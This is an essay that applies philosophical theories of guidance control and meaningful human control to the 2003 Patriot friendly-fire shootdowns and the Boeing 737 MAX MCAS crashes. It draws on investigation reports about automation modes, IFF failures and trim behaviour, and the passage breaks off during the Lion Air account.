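# The 2003 Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as tests of where human control lies

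## Guidance control and the choice of mechanism

The Patriot friendly-fire shootdowns of 2003 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 are four fatal events in which an automated system acted on false information while trained people sat at the controls. During the invasion of Iraq, American batteries of the Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three men aboard. In October 2018 and March 2019, two 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight software known as MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly lowered their noses in response to a faulty sensor reading. In each case, at least four candidates could be said to have made the decision, namely the operator at the console or in the cockpit, the software, the team that designed it, and the institution that approved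 it for use. All four contributed, so a complete causal history does not settle which of them made the decision.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out an influential theory of moral responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a book about free will, not machines. They hold that people are responsible for what they do when they exercise guidance control over it. An agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. In *Precis of My Way* (2010), Fischer explains that by "mechanism" he means roughly "way", and that he does not want to treat it as a thing. Ordinary practical reasoning is one mechanism, and a neurosurgeon's direct stimulation of the brain would be another, even if it produced the same choice.

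### Control without an alternative

Fischer contrasts guidance control with regulative control, which is the power to do something else instead. In his example, a driver steers right and the car goes right, but a steering fault he does not know about would have sent it right in exactly the same way whatever he tried. The driver has guidance control of the car even though he cannot make it go left. He would not have guidance control if a sneeze or a seizure had jerked the wheel.

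In Harry Frankfurt's thought experiments, a hidden intervener will take over the agent's brain at the least sign that the agent will choose differently than the intervener wishes. The agent chooses as the intervener wishes, so the intervener never acts, and most people judge the agent responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such cases are why Fischer assesses the mechanism that produces the choice and not the whole person. With the intervener standing by, the person cannot respond to a reason to do otherwise. But if the intervener were absent and the same process were at work, the person would choose differently when given a good reason to. The process therefore responds to reasons even though the person, in the actual situation, cannot choose otherwise.

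On this theory, showing that the crew could not have prevented an accident does not settle who had control, because a missing alternative matters only if it played some part in what actually happened. It plays no part in Fischer's example, where the driver never runs into the steering fault, but it does when a pilot keeps pulling back on the controls and the nose keeps dropping.

### Receptivity and reactivity

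Responding to reasons has two halves: recognising them (receptivity) and acting on them (reactivity). Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the definitions clause by clause. A mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive when it meets both of these conditions:

- It is regularly receptive to reasons. There are possible scenarios in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason. These scenarios must also form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
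- It is at least weakly reactive to reasons. There is at least one possible scenario in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of mechanism operates, and the agent recognises the reason and does otherwise because of it. This reason need not be moral.

The demand for a pattern excludes people whose responses to reasons make no sense. Suppose that someone buys a concert ticket for $50 and would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, but not a price of $6 million. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that we should not hold this buyer responsible for the purchase.

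Fischer and Ravizza deliberately set a much lower bar for reactivity than for receptivity. If a mechanism had to act on every good reason, nobody who knowingly did wrong would count as acting from a responsive one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* supplement, Matilda is waltzing and enjoying it immensely. She would stop for $1,000 or more, but not on hearing that her mother was badly hurt, though she would admit that she ought to. She is receptive to that reason but does not react to it, and she is responsible for continuing to dance. Fischer and Ravizza defend requiring only a single scenario in which the mechanism reacts by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any of them. Many critics reject this claim, and Fischer has since said that he could drop it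 if he had to without losing his main conclusions.

One of those critics, Alfred Mele, imagined Fred, whose fear of going out is so strong that he has not left his house in ten years and misses his daughter's wedding. Fred would leave if the house were on fire. By the definition above, that one scenario is enough to make him responsible for staying at home, and Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept this result. They add that he may well not be blameworthy for it, because a responsible person is only a candidate for praise or blame and may deserve neither. Finding that a pilot or a missile crew had guidance control therefore does not establish that they were at fault.

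Todd and Tognazzini's own objection concerns receptivity, and it bears more closely on automated systems. Their character Tony slaps you. He can recognise anyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. His mechanism meets both halves of the definition, since receptivity does not have to be perfect, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not see. Fischer and Ravizza could answer that this pattern of recognition is too odd to count as understandable. But then Tony would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, even though he can recognise her pain as a reason not to. Of the repairs that Todd and Tognazzini consider, the one that addresses the underlying problem also requires the agent to be able to recognise the reason actually present. Software that identifies nearly everything correctly but fails on one class of input resembles Tony, so it matters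 whether one asks about its responsiveness in general or its responsiveness to the fact that it missed.

### Making a mechanism one's own

Guidance control requires a mechanism that is the agent's own as well as responsive to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza describe Mary, a lifelong supporter of abortion rights. A surgeon secretly implants opposing preferences in her. The new preferences respond to reasons, since Mary would return to her old view if she came to see a good argument for it. Fischer and Ravizza still say she is not responsible for acting on them, because they are not hers. They become hers if she takes responsibility for them, for instance by finding out about the surgery and accepting the result.

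An agent takes responsibility, in this sense, by coming to believe that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly react to her because of those effects, for example with resentment or gratitude. Both beliefs must be appropriately based on her evidence. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, describes this as ordinary moral education, which people complete gradually as they grow up. The agent takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, so she does not have to repeat the process for each new act.

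An obvious objection is that ownership then depends on how people see themselves. Someone who never thinks of himself as a source of harm would escape responsibility, even though we often blame him for that very failure. Fischer and Ravizza have a defence, but the objection is especially strong for organisations, where each department can sincerely regard the harm as another department's business.

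### From persons to machines

Fischer and Ravizza were mostly thinking of processes inside one person's head. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) extended the theory to people who act through machines. They started from the dispute about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments had agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force but had not agreed on what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take it to mean control good enough to leave humans responsible for what the system does.

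The more familiar terms for a human's place in an automated process are "in the loop" and "on the loop". A human in the loop must act before the system can, while a human on the loop watches a system that will act anyway and can only stop or change what it does. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that both arrangements assume identifiable moments when a person can step in. The Patriot can be operated either way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt in a footnote that it counts as fully autonomous, because a human has to act in the clearance procedure before it engages a target, which puts the operator in the loop. In its automatic mode, though, the Patriot fires unless a human stops it, so the operator is on the loop.

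Neither position guarantees control. A person may influence part of the process but not the parts that matter more morally, or may lack the information and options to use the position. Even someone whose deliberate act contributes substantially to the result may not properly understand what the machine can do. Longo (2026) comes to the same view about drone swarms in disaster response in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*. The paper argues that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does, and that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator when nobody has explicitly assigned responsibility.

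Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply Fischer and Ravizza's account to machines by borrowing from philosophers who hold that the mind extends into tools and surroundings. If that is right, an autonomous system can be part of the mechanism through which human agents act. This step causes most of the difficulty with the four accidents. When the mechanism was a person's practical reasoning, its boundary was at least roughly familiar, but if it can include equipment and other people, the boundary could lie almost anywhere between a finger on a button and a government agency.

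Reasons-responsiveness becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons and facts relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between the human and the effect. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if her belief follows the truth, so that she would not hold it if it were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to a soldier who relies on a device to tell whether children are present at a target. The device tracks that fact if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were absent. A device can have a good record without meeting this condition. They give the example of an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies correctly, but its makers noticed that it was responding to snow in the background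 of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracking is more demanding than weak reactivity in one respect, since it requires a response to the reasons that matter in the circumstances, whereas weak reactivity requires a response to reasons in only one scenario. Tracking does not make a system good, because the reasons it tracks can be bad, as when a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. The definition requires the reasons to be human but does not specify whose they must be, which has since become a separate dispute.

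The ownership requirement becomes the tracing condition. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who meets both of these requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards her because of those effects and her role in them.

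Philosophers already used the word "tracing" in a different sense. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to respond to reasons at that moment, but we still hold him responsible because he chose to drink when he knew that he would drive. His responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. Fischer and Ravizza also rely on this idea, which concerns one person at two times and applies when something has gone wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to many people and to machines with some independence, and they make it a standing requirement that a system can fail even when no accident occurs. They insist that the condition requires somebody along the chain to be able and motivated to prevent the harm, in addition to helping find a culprit afterwards.

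The two ideas meet in their discussion of collision-avoidance systems, which steer aircraft out of each other's way. Before entering the cockpit, a pilot should check, himself or through others, that the equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked but did not, and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission in the older sense. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they failed in their part, responsibility may trace to them instead. Designers owe users a system that does not make such checks impossible or unduly hard.

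The same person must meet both requirements of the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits very well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. The system is outside meaningful human control because no one person has all the necessary understanding, even though all of it exists somewhere in the organisation.

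### The test, and a light with a button

Put together, these definitions give a procedure for any accident that involves a machine:

1. Describe what actually happened, including who or what did each thing and on what information.
2. Choose a mechanism: the operator, the software, the design team or the approving institution. This choice is the placement.
3. Hold the mechanism fixed, so that the same kind of process operates throughout.
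4. Vary the reasons present. Make the aircraft friendly or hostile, the sensor sound or faulty, the warning present or absent.
5. See whether the outcome changes, and whether it changes because the mechanism picked up the reason.
6. Ask who owns the mechanism, meaning who has taken responsibility for it on adequate evidence.

The second step is the weak point. In their reply to Michael Bratman, Fischer and Ravizza say they have no "well worked-out theory of mechanism individuation". They rely on intuition to tell mechanisms apart, which works tolerably in cases about surgeons and implanted desires. Whether any better rule exists is a separate question.

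A small case shows how much depends on the choice of mechanism. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre the example of a person whose task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on", and use it to show that someone can be in the loop without being in control. They do not apply Fischer and Ravizza's definitions to the case, but this is easy to do. Suppose the button starts a conveyor belt. The light comes on, the worker presses the button, and a colleague standing on the belt is hurt.

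If the worker's deliberation counts as the mechanism, that mechanism is moderately reasons-responsive. With it held fixed, a worker who was thinking about what to do would recognise a colleague on the belt, a fire alarm or an order to stop as a reason not to press. Some of these reasons are moral, and the pattern of what she recognises would make sense. In at least one of these scenarios she would not press. She also owns the mechanism, because she is an adult who knows that her actions affect other people.

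If we instead count the reflex as the mechanism, we hold fixed the link between the light and the finger and run through the same variations. The finger goes down every time. No one recognises a reason in any of these scenarios, so the mechanism is not receptive. It is not reactive either, because the definition of reactivity includes recognition. The worker may well own the reflex, in that she knows she has it and what it can do to people, but she has no guidance control over this particular press.

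The reflex seems to be the right mechanism to assess for the half-second in which the worker pressed, since she did not deliberate and the theory is about what actually happened. But she also decided to take the job, and she practised until she no longer had to think. If she could foresee where that might lead, the older kind of tracing makes her responsible, just as it does the drunk driver. If her employer drilled the reflex into her and kept quiet about the people on the belt, it makes the employer responsible.

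Holding the mechanism fixed is also difficult. If the colleague screams in one variation and the worker stops, the reflex may have responded to a reason, or the scream may have woken her up and deliberation taken over. Fischer and Ravizza face the same question about an addict who resists his drug only when a very strong reason gives him extra energy or focus. They answer that a different mechanism operates in that case. Their critics reply that nothing in the theory supports this reading over the one in which the same mechanism responds to the reason.

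The mechanism can also include more than the worker. Suppose a sensor is meant to turn the light on only when the belt is empty, and on this occasion it failed. If the mechanism is the sensor, the light and the finger together, it does respond to the presence of people, because when a colleague is on the belt, the light nearly always stays off and nobody presses the button. It does so even though the worker, its only human part, never considers whether anyone is there. That time it missed the only reason that mattered, as in Tony's case. Ownership is harder to assign. The engineer who installed the sensor may know how it fails but assume that the worker looks at the belt, while the worker may accept that the belt is her responsibility but believe that the sensor never fails. If so, nobody meets the tracing condition, even for a machine this simple.

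## The two Patriot shootdowns

According to a chapter of a US Army field manual, *Patriot Air Defense System*, a Patriot battery has one radar, eight launchers and an engagement control station, a truck-mounted cabin that holds the computer and the crew's consoles. Two people work at the consoles. According to slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) course, the tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage them, and the tactical control assistant helps with information about the target and fires the missile. Several batteries make up a battalion. In the battalion's command centre, a tactical director and an assistant monitor all the batteries and can give them orders.

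### How a battery comes to fire

The radar follows each object it detects, and the computer keeps a running record of the object's position and movement, called a track. To classify the track, or work out what the object is, the computer compares its flight profile and other characteristics with criteria stored in the software. The result appears on the crew's screens as a symbol, such as the one for a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile. To identify the track, or work out whose it is, the battery sends an IFF query and waits for a reply from the aircraft's transponder. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two kinds of IFF code, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4.

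A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft also fails to reply if its transponder is broken or the battery has not loaded its code. The computer counts the lack of a reply among the characteristics of a hostile missile, so a broken transponder can both remove evidence that an aircraft is friendly and add to the evidence that it is a missile.

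The engagement mode, which is unrelated to the numbered IFF modes, determines what happens next. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' work on such systems, much of it for the US Army, describes two engagement modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. The Army used automatic mode against ballistic missiles because engaging them is too fast and too complex for a person to take part in each step. Hawley criticises automatic mode as mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which operators can influence the system.

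A launcher on standby cannot fire in either of the battery's modes until someone returns it to ready. If the battery is in automatic mode and the computer is already tracking something it has classified as an incoming missile, returning a launcher to ready is enough to fire it.

The British report on the Tornado also describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning without direction from a higher headquarters, in this case because it was largely cut off from one. Another chapter of the field manual, *Command and Control Systems*, lists autonomous operation alongside centralised and decentralised operation as ways of running air-defence engagements. Operators of an autonomous battery may still have to authorise every shot.

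### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

At 2.48 in the morning, Kuwaiti time, on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado GR4A and killed its pilot and navigator instantly. British and American investigators used Greenwich time, in which it was still 22 March, so sources differ on the date. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board worked in parallel with the US Army's investigators and had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

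The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq. It was just under 18,000 feet and had begun to descend towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They launched in what they believed was self-defence, which the rules of engagement allowed.

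The Board traced the false classification to the criteria in the computer, which were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The missing IFF reply had causes in both the aircraft and the battery. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the appropriate times, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the system had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit might not have shown. The crew could have used the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF only if they had known about the failure. The battery's Mode 4 equipment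 was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Board was confident that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but found only that the lack of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. Mode 1 could have helped only if the fault had left that part of the transponder working.

The battery's communications equipment was also still in transit from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The equipment would have shown the crew a wider picture of the airspace, which the Board thought would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The Board believed that the poor connection might also have made it harder for the battery to get the Mode 1 codes, so the missing equipment may have weakened two safeguards that were supposed to back each other up.

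The Board's finding about delay is the most relevant to the test. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Board concluded that if this crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The software was thus capable of correcting its error, but the crew fired before it did. Waiting was also risky, because a crew that held fire against a real anti-radiation missile could have lost its radar and perhaps been killed.

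In all, the Board named eight contributory factors:

- the criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles;
- the rules of engagement for such missiles;
- the Patriot's firing doctrine and crew training;
- the battery's autonomous operation;
- its IFF procedures;
- the fault in the Tornado's IFF;
- the routing of aircraft and control of the airspace;
- the orders and instructions to aircrew.

The Tornado kept to the published height and speed. Its routing contributed to the shootdown because the planners had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach.

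US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, gave a much shorter explanation in May 2004. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The transponder failure was certainly part of the cause, but it does not explain why the criteria were loose enough for a descending Tornado to meet them, or why the crew had so little other information.

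### Which mode the Tornado battery was in

The Ministry of Defence summary does not specify the engagement mode, but its wording suggests that a person had to launch the missile. The Board wrote that the crew launched it and considered what would have happened if they had "delayed firing". In automatic mode, the missile would have launched unless the crew intervened, and the Board would more naturally have asked why they did not stop it.

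In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre writes that the battery was in a "semi-autonomous" mode, by which he means semi-automatic. He also writes that the operator accepted the computer's classification and authorised the engagement.

There is also some evidence for automatic operation. Hawley connects both shootdowns with the Army's reliance on automatic mode, and he describes the precautions that followed the loss of the Tornado as a way for batteries to *remain* in it. In his account of the F/A-18 case, he says the batteries were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which suggests that crews could set the system to fire automatically at ballistic missiles but not at other targets. If that is right, the battery in Kuwait could have been in automatic mode for ballistic missiles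 and still have needed a human decision to fire at a supposed anti-radiation missile. No published account confirms that this battery was set that way. Semi-automatic operation, which puts the operator in the loop, still has better support for the engagement that killed the Tornado's crew.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003: Central Command's account

Just after midnight on 2 April 2003, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18C back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk, with another F/A-18 nearby. Near Karbala, in central Iraq, he radioed that he could see two missiles launching and tried to evade them. They destroyed his aircraft within ten seconds and killed him.

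Central Command released a summary of its investigation more than 20 months later. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command centre, which also designated it as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, detected the aircraft and also identified it as a missile. Its crew decided that the missile was heading for them and for the unit they were defending. Because all three agreed, the operators became "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile. The command centre then ordered the launch of two interceptors. Central Command did not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a faster missile.

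The Post paraphrased the order, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the summary itself, in which the command centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and two missiles "were launched". The quotation leaves open who or what fired them. Central Command added that the soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but gave no details.

### The F/A-18: Hawley's account

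Hawley writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders had their batteries put the launchers on standby and leave the system in automatic mode. The Patriot then could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready, apparently because the commanders wanted a second look at each target first.

On 2 April the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion's command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, he meant that the batteries should prepare to engage, but they were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know that this would happen or forgot under pressure. An Army board later held that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement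 after launch, but Hawley attributes that judgement to hindsight.

Hawley also explains how a missile fired at a nonexistent ballistic missile hit an aircraft. The newer Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3, destroys its target by colliding with it and turns on its own radar seeker as it gets close. The seeker found the F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. Scharre offers the same explanation only as a possibility and reports that Army investigators still did not know why the missile had hit the aircraft. He cites correspondence with Hawley for this possibility, so the two accounts do not corroborate each other.

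With the launchers on standby, the automatic mode effectively had a human in the loop, because nothing could fire until someone gave an order. According to Hawley, the person who gave the order believed it meant something else.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Central Command's and Hawley's accounts differ over what the operators saw. According to Central Command, they mistook a real aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley, the radar showed a missile where there was no object at all, and the F/A-18 was simply in the wrong place. But in an earlier article for the Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley described the F/A-18 as having been "misclassified as a tactical ballistic missile".

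Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), describes a mechanism that could connect the two versions. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false ballistic-missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". A ghost track is a false target rather than a misread aircraft, but it appears only when there is an aircraft for the radars to follow. If this happened, the agreement that reassured the operators was very weak evidence, because the batteries' overlapping radars were producing the error they seemed to confirm. Ding links ghost tracks to the F/A-18 shootdown and finds them irrelevant to the loss of the Tornado.

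The accounts also differ over the order to fire. In the Post's version of Central Command's findings, the command centre ordered a launch, whereas in Hawley's account it ordered a preparation that set off a launch. A third source, independent of both, supports Hawley on the sequence of events. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, spent the weeks before the war and the first part of the invasion with the battalion that shot White down, but he had left by 2 April. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) relies on unnamed Army sources for the shootdown. They told him that the screens of Echo Battery, the battery that fired, showed a highly credible ballistic missile that several batteries were tracking, with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on Echo's own position. An officer in the command centre ordered Echo to bring its launchers up to operate, and that order led to an automated launch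 of two missiles. The crew could have called up data showing whether the target was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone could check.

The phrase "launch status" in Central Command's summary fits this sequence better than the Post's paraphrase does. It is therefore reasonably well established that the command centre changed the status of the launchers and that the system then launched the missile automatically. The tactical director's intention is less certain. Central Command wrote that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which makes the order sound like a decision to fire, but Hawley insists that it was not. This matters for the test because the director was mistaken about the target in either case, but if the launch was unintended, the director had also misunderstood the machine.

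Better evidence may not exist. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working. Soldiers had often complained to his team that the recorders broke down and that there were too few spares.

Riggs's account of the false tracks is more reliable, because he saw them himself in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told the reporters they had nearly brought down a Navy F/A-18. Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen such tracks before they came to Kuwait. A Patriot battery in Jordan had the same problem before the invasion, according to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, but nobody had warned the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

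His sources also describe crews who did not fire. Minutes after White's death, the label for the other F/A-18 changed from unknown target to ballistic missile on the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south. Alpha's officers had orders to launch, but they were further from the supposed threat and had more time, so they waited to examine the flight data. The next day Echo's radar showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command centre. Echo had authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the system and held fire. Riggs's sources believe those tracks were friendly aircraft.

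### The Defense Science Board's review

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined the Patriot's performance throughout the campaign. It published only a summary because the full report is classified. The task force called the Patriot's defense against ballistic missiles a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under their protection, destroying eight and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused any damage or loss of life.

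It then compared those nine engagements with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, a ratio of friendly to enemy of roughly 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, any single alarm is unreliable, even from a very accurate classifier. Suppose that a system recognises every real missile and wrongly flags only one friendly flight in 4,000. It will raise about one false alarm for every true one, so a hostile symbol on the crew's screen has no more than an even chance of marking a real missile. The task force's figures also imply that, with 60 batteries in the field, Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very improbable failure was likely to happen somewhere.

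A rough calculation supports this. If every battery had observed every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations, and the two shootdowns would amount to fewer than one per million. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements by American Patriot units, so the shootdowns made up 18 per cent of the times those units fired. Testers who looked only at the first rate could easily have found the system safe.

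The task force identified three main shortfalls. The Mode 4 IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had many times in training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems also shared far less information than planners tended to assume, so a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, as the one in Kuwait was. Finally, the Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the war in Iraq, where operators faced a handful of missiles among many friendly aircraft. Its protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, as they would need to under a heavy missile attack.

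These problems affected friendly pilots as well as Patriot crews. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot who believed a Patriot radar had targeted him fired a missile at the battery, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. The task force counted this as a third friendly-fire incident.

Its remedy for the Patriot itself was to give operators more involvement and control through changes to software, displays and training. One of these changes addressed the problem in Hawley's account of the F/A-18. Some units had continued to use standby to prevent automatic launches. The Army replaced this practice with a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement, so a crew can now prepare its launchers without also allowing them to fire.

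## MCAS and the two 737 MAX crashes

Each Patriot crew had to judge a false target once, in about a minute or less. The two 737 MAX crews were airborne for eleven minutes and five minutes, during which the software repeatedly acted on the same false reading and the pilots undid some or all of each movement. The fullest account of the first crash is the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The fullest account of the second is the *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by EAIB, Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau. Both bodies had the flight data and the cockpit voice recordings.

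### What MCAS was for

Two parts of the tail control whether a 737's nose rises or falls. The pilots move the elevators by pushing or pulling the control column. The horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface in front of the elevators, sets the balance. When its angle suits the aircraft's speed and loading, the aircraft is in trim and the pilot can hold it steady with almost no force. Otherwise, the pilot has to keep pulling or pushing. A cockpit scale shows the stabiliser's position in units of one degree, from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17 (fully nose-up).

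Pilots can trim the stabiliser with switches on each control wheel, which run an electric motor, or by hand with a wheel on either side of the centre console, at about 15 turns per unit of trim. Automatic functions use the same motor. Two cutout switches remove power from the motor, which stops every automatic movement but also disables the pilots' electric switches and leaves only the hand wheel.

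The MAX had larger, higher-mounted engines than the previous 737 model. According to a summary of a US congressional report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, MCAS pushed the nose down to compensate. KNKT and EAIB describe a narrower purpose. When a pilot flew by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack unusually high, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down so that the pilot had to pull harder to raise the nose further. EAIB explains that this increasing force was one of the cues that should warn a pilot of an approaching stall, in which the wing meets the air too steeply to produce enough lift.

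### How the original version worked

MCAS went through these steps, which Boeing changed during the 20-month grounding that followed the second crash:

1. The pilot was flying by hand, with the autopilot off and the flaps fully up.
2. The flight control computer in charge of MCAS received an angle of attack above a threshold. The threshold varied with the Mach number, the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound.
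3. The computer ran the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 units per second, three times as fast as other automatic trim with the flaps up. The angle of attack and the Mach number determined how far it went. The largest movement on the Ethiopian flight lasted nine seconds and covered 2.5 units.
4. If the angle of attack then fell below a lower threshold, MCAS returned the stabiliser to roughly its original position.
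5. If the pilot used the electric trim switches, they overrode MCAS at once and reset it.
6. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again if the reading was still too high.

The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack vane on each side of the nose and two flight control computers, each of which receives the reading from its own side. Only one computer controlled MCAS on any flight, so MCAS depended on one vane. The left computer controlled it on the first flight after the aircraft powered up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. A faulty left vane could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not on the next.

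Pulling back on the control column did not stop MCAS. On every 737, pulling back normally triggers switches that interrupt nose-down movement of the stabiliser. But MCAS had to move the stabiliser nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing modified the switches to suspend this protection whenever MCAS was active.

### What repeated movements add up to

Boeing assumed that pilots would use the trim switches to bring the aircraft fully back into trim after each MCAS movement. If they did not, the movements would accumulate.

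Recordings from the Ethiopian flight show that the captain needed nine seconds of nose-up trim to undo seven seconds of MCAS, so his switches moved the stabiliser at only about 0.2 units per second. A rough calculation can use that rate and assume that the stabiliser starts at 4.6 units, as it did on that flight, that each MCAS movement lasts the full nine seconds, and that the pilot responds with two seconds of nose-up trim.

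| Seconds elapsed | What has just happened | Stabiliser (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | MCAS activates | 4.6 |
| 9 | First movement ends | 2.2 |
| 11 | Pilot has trimmed nose-up for two seconds | 2.6 |
| 16 | MCAS activates again | 2.6 |
| 25 | Second movement ends | 0.1 |

After 25 seconds the stabiliser is almost at its nose-down limit. A pilot who never touched the switches would have been better off, because MCAS would not have reset and would have moved the stabiliser only once, to 2.2 units. To fully reverse one full movement, the pilot had to hold the switch for about twelve seconds, and MCAS would start again five seconds after that. Pilots could also cut each movement short by trimming as soon as it began, but they had to keep doing so while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

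The lower the stabiliser setting, the harder the pilots must pull to keep the nose up, and the force increases with speed. Eventually the elevators can no longer compensate.

### Lion Air 610

The false reading on Lion Air flight 610 came from a replacement angle-of-attack sensor, which mechanics at Denpasar, on Bali, installed on the left side of the aircraft on 28 October 2018. The sensor read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not reveal the error. The crew of the next flight used the cutout switches to stop the resulting MCAS activations and landed in Jakarta, but in their written report they noted only that the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed and that a warning light for the controls had come on. An engineer worked on the air-pressure lines and released the aircraft. KNKT concluded that engineers could not have found the sensor error by following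 the procedures for the reported faults.

An alert reading "AOA DISAGREE" would have indicated a problem with the angle-of-attack vanes. Boeing intended it to be standard on the MAX, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20 per cent of airlines had chosen the indicator, and Lion Air had not.

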